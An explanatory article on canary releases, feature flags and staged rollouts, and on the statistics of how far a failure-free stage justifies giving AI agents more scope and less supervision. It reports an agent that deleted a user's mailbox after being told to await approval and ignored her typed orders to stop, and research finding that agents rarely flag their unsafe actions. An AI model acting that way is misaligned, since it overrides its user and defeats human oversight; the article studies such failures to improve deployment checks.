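# Canary releases, feature flags and staged rollouts as evidence for widening the scope of AI agents

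## What staged rollouts are and what they are asked to prove about agents

A staged rollout releases new software to successively larger or different groups of users, with a decision between stages on whether to continue. Web companies developed the practice during the 2000s so that a faulty update would hurt a few users instead of all of them, and it is now standard across the industry. Companies and public agencies have begun to apply it to AI agents, which are programs that take actions on someone's behalf. In these rollouts, they often grant permissions in stages, such as permission to send messages, change files or work unsupervised. An agent that has caused no visible trouble at one stage gets more users, more tools or more freedom at the next.

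### One change on its way from 1% to everyone

Suppose a company runs an email service with two million users, and its engineers have written a new spam filter. They install it on all the servers next to the old one, behind a *feature flag*, a setting that turns a function on or off for chosen users without installing new code. Then they turn the flag on for a random 1% of users, or 20,000 people. The rest keep the old filter and serve as the *control group*. For a day or two, the engineers compare the two groups' error messages, loading times and how often people move a message out of the spam folder. If the new filter does no worse, they raise the share to 10%, then to 50%, then to everyone. If it does worse, they turn the flag off. This is called a *rollback*, a return to the previous version or setting.

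The 1% step is a *canary release*, a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, which engineers compare with the unchanged remainder before the release goes further. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines the term similarly and treats this comparison as the core of the method. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes an imaginary games company that takes a similar path but releases new code to its own staff before a random 1% of users. Hodgson distinguishes the staff stage from the canary because a canary group is chosen at random and the staff group is hand-picked. A random 20,000 users will have roughly the same habits, devices and mailbox sizes as everybody else, but the company's employees may well differ.

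### Where the practice came from

The term "canary release" comes from coal mining, where toxic gas overcame a caged canary before it overcame the miners, giving them time to get out. Sato (2014) noted in *Canary Release* that companies had used the technique for some time, often calling it a phased or incremental rollout.

At the photo-sharing site Flickr, engineers all worked on one copy of the code and released it several times a day. A feature that took months to build would have gone out half finished, so they put it behind a flag. The code was then already on the servers, and launching the feature meant changing one word in a settings file, according to Flickr's *Flipping Out*. The chat company IMVU was deploying new code fifty times a day by early 2009, according to a post on the blog Startup Lessons Learned (2009). Sato says IMVU's system also monitored business figures and automatically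 rolled a release back when they worsened by a statistically significant amount. Facebook released most changes weekly in three steps, according to *Development and Deployment at Facebook* by Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck. The code went to internal servers that only engineers could reach, then to a few thousand machines serving a small fraction of real users, and then to all servers.

Releasing so often kept each release small. Feitelson and colleagues point out that with little new code in each release, engineers can usually trace a new problem to the latest changes and can revert a single change without disturbing the rest. The practice developed around frequent, small, reversible changes like these. The spam filter fits this pattern because it sorts messages into folders, and users can still move wrongly sorted messages back after a rollback.

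### When the release is a permission to act

Definitions of an AI agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), identifies their common features as some degree of independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, toward a goal that a user has set. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to tools, which are programs the model can call to search, write files or make payments.

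Suppose the email company builds an agent. At first the agent reads incoming mail and drafts replies, which the user sends or discards. Later the company lets it send replies, and later still lets it delete mail that it classes as useless. The engineers can put each ability behind a flag, and to them the release looks much like the spam filter's. The software may not even change between the drafting stage and the sending stage. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares this with ordinary working life, where an employee may be fully able to do a job alone and still need someone's approval. The paper's scheme of autonomy levels, written for the oil company ExxonMobil, has a break where an agent stops advising and starts acting, after which "failures become actions rather than advice."

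A bad draft wastes a minute of the user's time, but if an agent sends a bad email to a customer, turning off the feature flag does not recall it. IMDA gives a similar example of reversibility, in which an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly but cannot so easily undo a message to an outside party. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) makes the general point that a rollback restores a configuration but does not undo irreversible actions in the outside world. The safety of staged rollouts has depended heavily on how easily a release can be reversed, and this is only partly possible when an agent has permission to send or delete.

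### More use, more scope, less supervision

Once the agent has drafted replies for 1% of users without trouble, the company can give the same agent to 10% of users. This raises *exposure*, which is how much people use a system (the number of tasks, requests, trips or miles). It doesn't change *scope*, which is what an agent may do (its tools, data, permissions and kinds of task). The company can widen scope by letting the agent send or delete mail. It can also stop requiring users to approve each reply before it goes out. That reduces *supervision*, the share of the agent's work that a person approves or watches while it happens. IMDA makes nearly the same distinction between scope and supervision, but calls them "action-space" and "autonomy".

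The spam filter's rollout only raised exposure. The 10% group ran the same code for the same purpose as the 1% group, and random selection made the two groups alike, so the results from one were direct evidence about the other. A record of drafting is much less direct evidence about deleting. An agent that has written 50,000 drafts without the power to delete has had no chance to delete the wrong thing. It may have shown that it can tell an invoice from an advertisement, which is relevant, but the company has not yet seen how it behaves with a delete command.

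Reducing supervision raises a different difficulty, because the agent's good record may be partly due to its users. Suppose they corrected one draft in thirty before sending it. The company can work out how the agent would have done alone only if it counted those corrections and users caught most of the errors.

Actual rollouts tend to widen several things at once. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. By IMDA's account, the first phase covered GovTech employees and low-risk systems, and the agents could not connect to external tool servers. The second phase, which was just starting in mid-2026, adds developers at other agencies and later outside contractors, opens a list of approved external tools, and lets agents run some commands in an isolated environment without asking a person each time. It therefore increases exposure and scope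 while reducing supervision. To support this step, GovTech also built central logging and had testers attack the new safeguards. Much of the evidence for the second phase has to come from that work, because the first phase involved none of the external tools.

### Limiting harm and giving evidence

The 1% stage of the spam filter's rollout kept a possibly bad filter away from 99% of users and gave the engineers reason to think the next stage would be safe. Keeping the group small is enough to limit exposure, but it also limits the data the engineers have for judging the next stage.

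Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, found that teams at LinkedIn often waited in the early stages of a rollout for a statistically significant result that such a small group was unlikely to give. The company ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and teams spent about six days at a 5% stage, almost as long as at a 50% stage. Xu, Duan and Huang wrote that the early stages are "for risk mitigation and not for decision-making". They advised leaving those stages as soon as the risk looked small, then spending at least a week at the share of traffic that gives the best measurement.

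The reason is a short piece of statistics. If a fraction *q* of users gets the new version and the rest form the control group, the variance of the measured difference between the groups (how much it jumps around by chance) is proportional to

1 / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

At an even split, *q* = 0.5, this comes to 4. At *q* = 0.01 it comes to about 101. With the same total traffic, a 1% canary therefore has about 25 times the variance of an even split and a margin of error about five times as wide. A smaller, longer trial can also lose more money than a larger, shorter one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that lowers revenue by 1%. They could not detect this effect at a 10% share even after two weeks, but two days at 50% would be enough. The two-week trial loses as much money as 1.4 days of full release (10% of 14 days), while the two-day trial loses as much as one day (50% of 2 days).

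Practitioners differ on how sharply to separate the two jobs. Sato advises keeping canary releases, which should finish within minutes or hours, apart from A/B tests, which are controlled comparisons of two versions and may need days of data. Google treats canarying as effectively an A/B test, in which engineers gain confidence as they enlarge the group. The difference matters a great deal for subtle or uncommon faults, but hardly at all for crashes and failed requests, which show up quickly, so one small stage can do both jobs.

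Both jobs are harder with agents. A small group limits harm only where harm grows with the number of users. Google's simple model of canary risk assumes this for failed requests, and a footnote excludes incidents such as a data leak. An email agent can do serious damage with just one user, for example by forwarding a confidential contract to a competitor. The control group also loses much of its value as evidence once the agent's scope widens. If the agent starts deleting emails, users without it have no automatic deletions to compare, so engineers have to decide what counts as a wrong deletion and then find the cases.

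Recent writing on agents nonetheless relies on staged operation for evidence. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, an agent may act on its own within set bounds only after repeated good results in canaries and in shadow mode, where it proposes actions without carrying them out. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which concerns agents for scientific computing, a person must still approve every job an agent submits. Lifting that rule for a class of actions would require evidence that the agent performs them reliably without human correction. The canary stage in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) is closer to a way of limiting damage, with automatic rollback when, for example, the pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal. For Lonkar, the canary contains the damage, and the statistical case for adopting a change has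 to come beforehand, from tests on tasks that played no part in developing it. This is the clearest of these positions, though Lonkar has tried it only in a simulation.

Whether a staged rollout can justify widening an agent's scope depends largely on how useful the rollout still is as evidence when the thing being released is the agent's permission to act.

### What a clean stage can miss

A *clean stage* is a rollout stage in which nobody observed a relevant failure. A faulty agent can still have a clean stage, for several reasons. A *rare failure* happens so seldom that a stage of ordinary size will probably contain none. A *silent failure* leaves the monitored measures looking normal. Feitelson and colleagues give the example of a small bug in Facebook's ranking of news stories that puts some in the wrong order and sets off no alarm. A *delayed failure* has effects that become visible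 only after the stage ends, as when the email agent deletes a warranty and its owner first looks for it a year later. A *dormant fault* is a defect in deployed software that does nothing until a particular condition occurs. Feature flags can let such faults into deployed software because, as Hodgson notes, teams use them to ship untested code switched off.

A longer stage helps catch rare failures, but it can't reveal a dormant fault if the triggering condition never arises in that stage. Something like this seems to have happened with an email agent in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had been trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this worked for weeks. Yue then gave the agent access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete,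 but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting mail and ignored her typed orders to stop, until she ran to the computer and halted it. Goldman reports that the entire inbox was lost, while the summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a session to make room for more. The agent lost her instruction in the process. If she is right, the test inbox was too small to trigger the fault, and more weeks of clean results there would not have revealed it. She had moved the agent to a bigger mailbox but kept the same tool and instruction, and most people would not have thought of that as a new kind of use.

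Companies that run robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, also expand their services in phases. A company usually starts with a specialist behind the wheel and later moves to *rider-only operation*, with no specialist in the vehicle. This phase may begin as an *employee-only service* before opening to the public, as Waymo has done in several cities. Every phase has an *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is approved to operate. Adding cars increases exposure, adding freeways widens the scope, and removing the specialist from the car reduces supervision.

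## Google's canary tests: what a small share of traffic can detect

By 2018 Google was putting hundreds of thousands of changes a day through an automatic canary comparison (Davidovič and Beyer, *Canary Analysis Service*, 2018). That article and the canarying chapter in Google's reliability handbook describe the method in enough detail to show which faults a small share of traffic will reveal.

A rollout tool, the program that installs new versions, puts the change on a few canary servers, and some of the servers still running the old version act as the control. Both groups handle live requests at the same time. An analysis service collects the same measurements from each, such as how often programs crash and what share of requests fail, and needs at least five minutes of data. A statistical test compares each pair of measurements and returns a pass or a fail, and a single fail is normally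 enough to fail the canary. Depending on the result, the rollout tool continues, rolls back or alerts an engineer. *FIRE* (2026) lists Google's system with others that Netflix, Microsoft and Meta have built on the same pattern.

### A fault in 5% of the traffic

Google illustrates the benefit with a web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If engineers install it everywhere, a fifth of all requests fail until they repair it. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is

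0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

For a service with a million requests an hour, that means 10,000 failures an hour instead of 200,000.

A 1% error rate is also harder to notice, because on a chart of the whole service it may look like normal variation. The fault becomes obvious only when the monitoring system separates the two versions and shows 20% errors for the canary and almost none for the control.

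This is Google's simple model of canary risk. It assumes that harm is proportional to the traffic exposed to the fault and never spreads beyond the test group, that load is uniform, and that engineers take about as long to detect and reverse the fault with a canary as without one. That last assumption probably holds for a 20% error rate, but a subtler fault takes longer to show up in a small group. If engineers took 20 times as long to notice it at 5% of traffic as in a full release, just as many requests would fail.

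### What a pass means

Davidovič and Beyer write that the comparison answers the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" and that the service does not try to establish whether the new version is healthy in absolute terms. A pass means that the new version did about as well as the old one, on the chosen measures, for as long as the test ran. If the old version of an email program loses one message in 10,000 and the new version loses messages at the same rate, the new version passes.

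Small declines can also add up across releases. One test Google mentions checks that a measure has not risen by more than 5%. Ten releases that each made a service 4% slower could all pass this test and together make the service 48% slower. Google therefore advises engineers to check absolute targets as well, such as the share of requests a service is supposed to answer successfully.

Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that relative comparisons work very badly on a measure that is typically zero. This mattered little at Google, where most measures worth testing fluctuate all the time, but it is more serious for an agent's worst mistakes. If an email agent sends a confidential file to a stranger once in 100,000 tasks, both groups will normally show zero such incidents, and how reassuring that is depends on how many tasks the groups ran.

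Google's service also uses earlier releases to determine what is normal for each program. If a measure regularly fails its test, the service treats the failure as a property of the program and ignores it. This reduces false alarms, but it is dangerous when an engineer keeps retrying a release that failed for a good reason, because the service eventually classifies the bad behaviour as normal and stops flagging it. Some engineers have also ignored a failed canary and released broken software.

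### Making the two groups comparable

The canary's traffic has to resemble the traffic that the new version will handle later. A few thousand requests may be enough if they are all alike, but a service with many functions needs more. Performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at night can miss them. But a company that releases daily can't run each canary for a week, and Google concedes that these requirements can conflict.

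Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises longer waits between rollout groups, measured in hours and days rather than minutes, so that people in different regions and people who do different tasks have time to use the service normally. Google says a canary for long jobs such as video encoding should last at least as long as one job. The same would apply to an agent that spends two weeks arranging a purchase, since a five-minute test would cover only the beginning of the task.

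Engineers also need to know whether the change caused any difference they see, because servers differ in age, hardware and workload. A newly started server is often slower than one that has run for days because its cache, a store of recently used data, is still empty. Spinnaker is an open-source release tool from Netflix and Google. Its *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same number of servers and amount of traffic. It also recommends at least 50 data points per measure, which usually take several hours to collect. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, suggest checking the method by running the same version in both groups, where any failure is a false alarm.

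Some companies replace the whole system at once and compare its behaviour before and after. Google considers this risky because so much else changes over time. After a Monday release, for instance, engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend. A company that stops requiring approval for all of an agent's actions at once can make only this kind of comparison. Machine-learning models add another difficulty because their input data may change during the test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that using canary releases for models under such conditions "has received little formal treatment."

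Even when the canary and control run at the same time, they usually share databases, networks and other services. These are *shared failure domains*, parts of the system where one fault can affect both groups. If the canary overloads a shared database, the control slows down as well, and the comparison may show no difference. Absolute targets help here too. Google's service can also compare the database servers that handle the canary's requests with those that handle the control's, if engineers have kept the two sets of servers separate.

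KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* that the most damaging faults often cross from one service into another. Meta uses past data to find which services depend on one another, and it checks the important neighbours of any service about to change.

### Checking early without raising false alarms

An engineer watching a canary checks the results repeatedly in order to stop a bad release quickly. With ordinary statistical tests, this makes false alarms more likely. A test designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if the engineer runs it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. Even when two versions are identical, the measured difference between them fluctuates by chance as data comes in, so an engineer who checks after every measurement and stops at the first alarming result has thousands of opportunities to be misled.

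*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) used a simulation to measure how repeated testing affects false alarms. The simulation drew numbers for two groups from the same distribution, so any difference detected was a false alarm, and tested after every new pair until each group had 5,000 numbers. In 100 runs, two standard tests with a nominal 5% error rate gave false alarms in 64 and 57 runs, while the paper's method gave none.

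Their method is a *sequential test*, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often anyone checks the results. At Netflix, where they worked, one important measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. For each group, the test estimates the share of videos that start within one second, within two seconds, and within every other possible delay, then draws a margin of error around the whole curve. It raises an alarm when the two groups' margins no longer overlap at some point. The test can therefore also catch a change that makes the longest waits more common without changing the average delay.

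The protection comes from a wider margin. For *n* measurements and an accepted false-alarm probability α, the margin for a single look is

√( ln(2/α) / 2*n* ),

while the margin that stays valid at every look is

0.85 √( (ln ln(*en*) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / *n* ),

where *e* is about 2.718. With 1,000 measurements and α = 0.05, the first comes to 4.3 percentage points and the second to 8.7. The engineer pays for the freedom to look at any time with a margin about twice as wide.

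Large faults are still easy to find. In one Netflix canary, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Passing a release takes far more data. Lindon and colleagues let the test stop and accept the new version once it can rule out any difference larger than a tolerance the engineers choose. For a tolerance of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the paper's formulas imply that a single look needs about 350,000 measurements in each group and that the sequential test may need up to 1.3 million. A fault that affects one video in 1,000 moves the curve by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a release with that fault could still pass.

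Netflix collects so many measurements that it can often do this. According to the paper, tests on a rarely used device take longer because the data arrives slowly. Data on an agent's serious errors may arrive more slowly still, particularly if a person has to read each case to recognise the error.

### Evidence that canaries prevent outages

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems (written reviews of incidents) from 2010 to 2017. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages and configuration changes another 31%. About two thirds therefore began with a release of some kind, which is a good reason to watch releases closely. These figures don't show how many outages canary tests prevented.

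The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this figure but do not explain how Waze arrived at it.

Google had trouble measuring how much the service helps. According to Davidovič and Beyer, the team considered letting some failed canaries through as a test, but the size of an outage depends so much on chance that the result would have been unclear. Instead, the team read the reviews of large outages, looking for ones that the service could have prevented but did not. Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the service has likely prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem, and that Google groups that don't use it have noticeably more such outages. Those groups may differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, a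 check that stops crashing software within minutes, on this scale, very likely does some good.

A large first stage is much less useful if nobody makes the comparison well. The food-delivery company CloudKitchens released software to three regions in turn, 60 minutes apart, so the first region was in effect a 33% canary. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* reports that engineers had to notice problems in the first region and halt the release themselves, and that their alerts missed some bad changes. Many bad releases reached the third region.

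Automatic checks also depend on people, because engineers start to ignore a check that often fails for no reason. Meta runs automatic health checks on every code and configuration change, and it cut their false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. That makes the remaining alarms more believable, though KL and colleagues point out that a check too loose to ever fire catches nothing. They also found that most teams never changed the default checks, which cover such things as processor use, memory, crashes and error rates. A change that returned wrong answers quickly and without an error message could pass all of these.

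### Gandalf and failures that come late

The most detailed published results come from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors releases across Azure and can stop them automatically. Engineers start more than 300 rollouts a day, and on about 45% of Azure's clusters (groups of servers) several components change on the same day, so when something breaks, it is often unclear which change caused it. According to Microsoft, some faults are also too slight in any one cluster for a local monitor to detect, but they add up worldwide.

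Gandalf groups error messages into types and predicts from the past 30 days how often each type should occur. A count more than four standard deviations from the prediction is an anomaly. The system then looks for a rollout that matches the anomaly's time and place. Each fault counts as a vote to blame the components that changed on that machine shortly before it, and as a veto on blaming any that changed only afterwards, since a fault that was already happening before an update probably has another cause. Finally, a classifier trained on earlier cases uses the number of machines and customers affected to decide whether to stop the rollout.

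Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. The paper reports its *recall*, the share of real faults that it caught, as 100% because bad rollouts caused no high-impact outages. Gandalf may have missed lesser faults without lowering that figure. The paper also reports that Gandalf blocked 99.2% of suspicious rollouts before they reached the main production stage. This figure, too, counts only the problems that Gandalf detected.

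Li and colleagues report that Gandalf achieved 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall over more than 1,200 regional rollouts of the services that manage Azure's machines. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of 39 real problems, a recall of about 95% by the usual definition. The published 99.8% seems to be the share of all rollouts in which it missed nothing. Both figures are good, but anyone deciding how far to trust a stage that raised no alarm needs the lower one, because it measures how often Gandalf catches a real fault.

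Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of a rollout, but others take days. A program with a memory leak, for example, keeps using more memory without releasing it, and may run normally for hours before the machine runs out. Other faults appear only when a customer opens a particular folder or turns on a particular service. In one case, an update to networking software installed new drivers but missed the matching firmware, the software built into a device, on one version of the hardware. The affected machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours later. Gandalf traced the crashes to the update while it was still at an early stage of its rollout.

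It catches both kinds by running two analyses side by side. A fast one covers the hour before and the hour after each update and can give a decision in about five minutes. A slower one covers 30 days and takes about three hours. The slower analysis may later stop a rollout that the fast one allowed to continue.

The slow analysis has to decide how strongly to suspect an update that happened days ago. Gandalf counts the faults within 1 hour, 24 hours and 72 hours of the update, and then all faults up to the present. It combines them in the score

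*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ log( (*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1) ),

where *P*ᵢ is the number of votes in each window, *B* is the number of vetoes and the weights *w*ᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose an update causes 40 faults and there are no vetoes. If all 40 come in the first hour, they count in every window and the weights add up to 15. If they all come on the third day, they count only in the last two windows and the weights add up to 3, which gives a fifth of the score. This is sensible when dozens of other updates have happened in the meantime, but it means that a late fault makes a weaker case against its real cause.

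Gandalf sometimes attributes a failure to the wrong update. Li and colleagues describe an update that accidentally deleted an important folder but did no immediate harm. A later update to a customer's operating system failed because the folder was missing, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update.

A fault can also appear after the rollout has finished. Only a little over a fifth of Azure's rollouts lasted more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), so a fault that takes two days to appear will often do so after the new version is running everywhere. The 30-day analysis can still find the cause, but by then the small first stage no longer limits the damage.

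Conference slides published by USENIX (2022) describe an Azure change that passed its tests because the tests supplied files that the new code needed but the released version lacked. The change entered the canary stage on 6 January and continued through the rollout for the next week "without any observable issues." The code was meant to help set up new Azure regions, a task that ordinary traffic in existing regions would not trigger.

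## How far a stage without failures supports the next one

A stage without failures is weak evidence when the stage is short and failures are rare. Suppose a company's AI agent will do 200,000 tasks a day at full release. It fails badly on one task in 10,000, such as by sending confidential figures to the wrong person, but the company doesn't know this rate. The company gives the agent to 1% of its customers for three days, during which it does 2,000 tasks a day, or 6,000 in all.

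If every task has the same chance of failing and the tasks don't affect one another, the chance that all 6,000 go well is

0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The canary stage is therefore slightly more likely to be clean than not. At full release, the same agent fails 20 times a day.

### The rule of three

After a clean stage, the engineers can work out which failure rates would have made that result surprising. If each task fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* equals ln 20, or about 3, so

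*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 6,000 tasks the bound is 1 in 2,000, or 100 bad failures a day at full release. The engineers can rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence, but they can't distinguish the actual agent, which would have 20 bad failures a day, from a perfect one.

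The 95% means only that if the true failure rate were above 1 in 2,000, fewer than 5% of such canary stages would have no failures. The probability that this agent's failure rate is below that bound also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

By the same rule, the company needs a stage of 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000. That takes 15 days at 1% of traffic, or a day and a half at 10%. Both stages produce about three failures on average, so the larger, shorter one does no more harm as long as the engineers hear of each failure quickly. If they hear a day late, the 10% stage produces about two more failures in the meantime, compared with 0.2 for the 1% stage.

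These figures hold only if somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a tenth of them, the engineers need 300,000 tasks, or 150 days at 1%, for the same 95% chance of seeing one, and about 30 failures happen in that time. The upper bound on the failure rate from the three-day stage also rises tenfold, to 1 in 200 tasks, or 1,000 failures a day at full rollout.

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but agents do fail without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines incidents in a working agent system in which no task visibly failed and every detector stayed green. People discovered these incidents hours to months later. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of their unsafe actions, and that 75% of those actions were irreversible. A failure that takes a week to surface also goes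 unnoticed in a three-day stage, which is one reason Microsoft's Gandalf looks back over 30 days.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour after the release of GPT-5.4 and found none. By the rule of three, that would exclude any given kind more common than about 1 in 233,000 responses. But they assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the search excludes only kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses.

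Counting tasks can also overstate the evidence. If each customer gives the agent ten tasks a day, the canary group is 200 people out of 20,000. Some faults depend more on the person than on the task, such as those triggered by an unusual mailbox setting, and for these the stage amounts to 200 trials instead of 6,000. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of customers, or 300 people, could have such a setting. Running the stage longer with the same 200 people would not lower that figure, but moving it to a new group every few days would.

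The rule also applies only to failures that the company has thought to look for. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. They tested their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that this chance was below 10%. That is a loose bound for so much testing, and it doesn't account for severity, so a misnamed file counts as much as a deleted database.

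The same calculation applies to fatal crashes involving robotaxis, such as Waymo's. In the United States, fatal crashes occur about once in 100 million miles of driving. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. No company can drive that far before its first release.

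### Confidence for a limited time ahead

Bishop and colleagues therefore calculate only the probability that a system with no mishaps so far will complete a stated amount of further operation without one. A company that will review its agent again next week needs this probability only for the coming week. Their examples are self-driving vehicles, but the mathematics applies to any series of tasks.

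The calculation uses two numbers. The first, *P*, is the probability, judged before the stage began, that the system has no fault capable of causing the relevant failure. The second, *k*, is the ratio of future to past operation, so *k* = 5 means the next stage has five times as many tasks as the company has already observed.

Suppose first that the agent does have a fault, and that it would get through the past stage without a failure with probability *x*. It would then get through both the past stage and the next one with probability *x*ᵏ⁺¹. A faultless agent gets through both for certain. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the next stage will be clean, given that the last one was, is the chance that both are clean divided by the chance that the last one is:

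(*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*ᵏ⁺¹) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*).

Nobody knows *x*, because nobody knows how often a faulty agent would fail. Bishop and colleagues assume the most pessimistic case, using a result that Strigini and Povyakalo published in 2013. In the formula, this means choosing the *x* between 0 and 1 that makes the fraction smallest. Assigning probability to several possible failure rates instead of one can't make the fraction smaller.

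For *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the minimum is at about *x* = 0.69:

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69⁶) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) ≈ 0.911 / 0.969 ≈ 0.94.

After 6,000 clean tasks, someone who was 90% sure that the agent had no serious fault can be at least 94% sure that the next 30,000 tasks will be clean. The 94% figure is for the worst case, a fault that occurs about once in 16,000 tasks. A much more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a much rarer one would probably not appear in the next stage either.

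The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future operation for which a failure-free record supports a chosen level of confidence. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the *P* a decision-maker needs for different horizons. Their figures for 95% confidence are below, with what each horizon would mean for the agent after its 6,000 clean tasks.

| *k* | Further tasks | Time at full release | *P* needed for 95% confidence |
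|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 9 minutes | 0.50 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 43 minutes | 0.82 |
| 3 | 18,000 | 2.2 hours | 0.90 |
| 5 | 30,000 | 3.6 hours | 0.92 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 7.2 hours | 0.93 |
| 100 | 600,000 | 3 days | 0.95 |

At *k* = 1, the clean stage raises confidence from 82% to 95%. At *k* = 100, a jump from 1% of traffic to all of it for an equal time, three clean days add only about a third of a percentage point (the unrounded *P* in that row is about 0.947), so a company that makes this jump is relying on what it believed before the canary started.

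Smaller steps make better use of the same evidence. With *P* = 0.9, each stage can be three times as large as everything before it. After three days at 1%, the agent can run for three days at 3%, three at 12%, three at 48%, and nearly six at full release. Before each step, the company has at least 95% confidence that it will be free of failures. The agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 9% chance of reaching the end of the 3% stage without a failure, and less than one chance in 10,000 of reaching the end of the 12% stage without one. If people notice only a tenth of its failures, however, it has a 38% chance of reaching the 48% stage with no noticed failures.

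The smaller steps make it more likely that a fault appears while few customers have the agent. They don't reduce the chance that the agent has a fault, which is still up to 10%.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

Because so much depends on *P*, it matters how people estimate it. Bishop and colleagues point to good development practice and extensive checking of the code as evidence, and say that deciding how much confidence such evidence deserves is a separate problem. Engineers have misjudged this badly before. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

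A very simple system, such as a device that brakes when a laser detects a fixed obstacle, can plausibly have a high probability of being free of faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect this of complex systems that depend on machine learning, and experiments with language models support them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 313 harmful requests on five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors over so many answers may account for part of the increase. Still, a model that refused a request once may well comply on a later attempt.

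For such systems, *P* can instead stand for the probability that the failure rate is below some very small bound. Suppose the engineers are 92% sure that the agent fails at most once in 10 million tasks. Over the next 30,000 tasks, a rate that low adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the risk, so the table still roughly holds. Over a year at full release, or 73 million tasks, the agent could fail about seven times, so the table no longer applies. Running longer without failures doesn't solve this, because the worst case is still a rate equal to the bound. The engineers need other evidence, such as simulations or checks of particular safeguards, to justify a smaller bound.

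The method also cannot handle a failure. A single mishap proves that the system has a fault, so *P* falls to zero and the confidence horizon disappears. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe vehicle should have no serious accidents. The method is much less useful for an agent whose operator expects and accepts a bad failure every few weeks.

### Why growth shortens the horizon

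A confidence horizon is an amount of operation, such as 30,000 tasks or 600 vehicle-months, and a larger fleet gets through that amount sooner. Bishop and colleagues work this out for a factory that adds vehicles at a constant rate. The number of vehicles grows in proportion to time *t*, so the total distance driven grows in proportion to *t*². The horizon ends when the total reaches *k* + 1 times its present value, which happens when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √(*k* + 1). The time remaining is therefore

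(√(*k* + 1) − 1) *t*.

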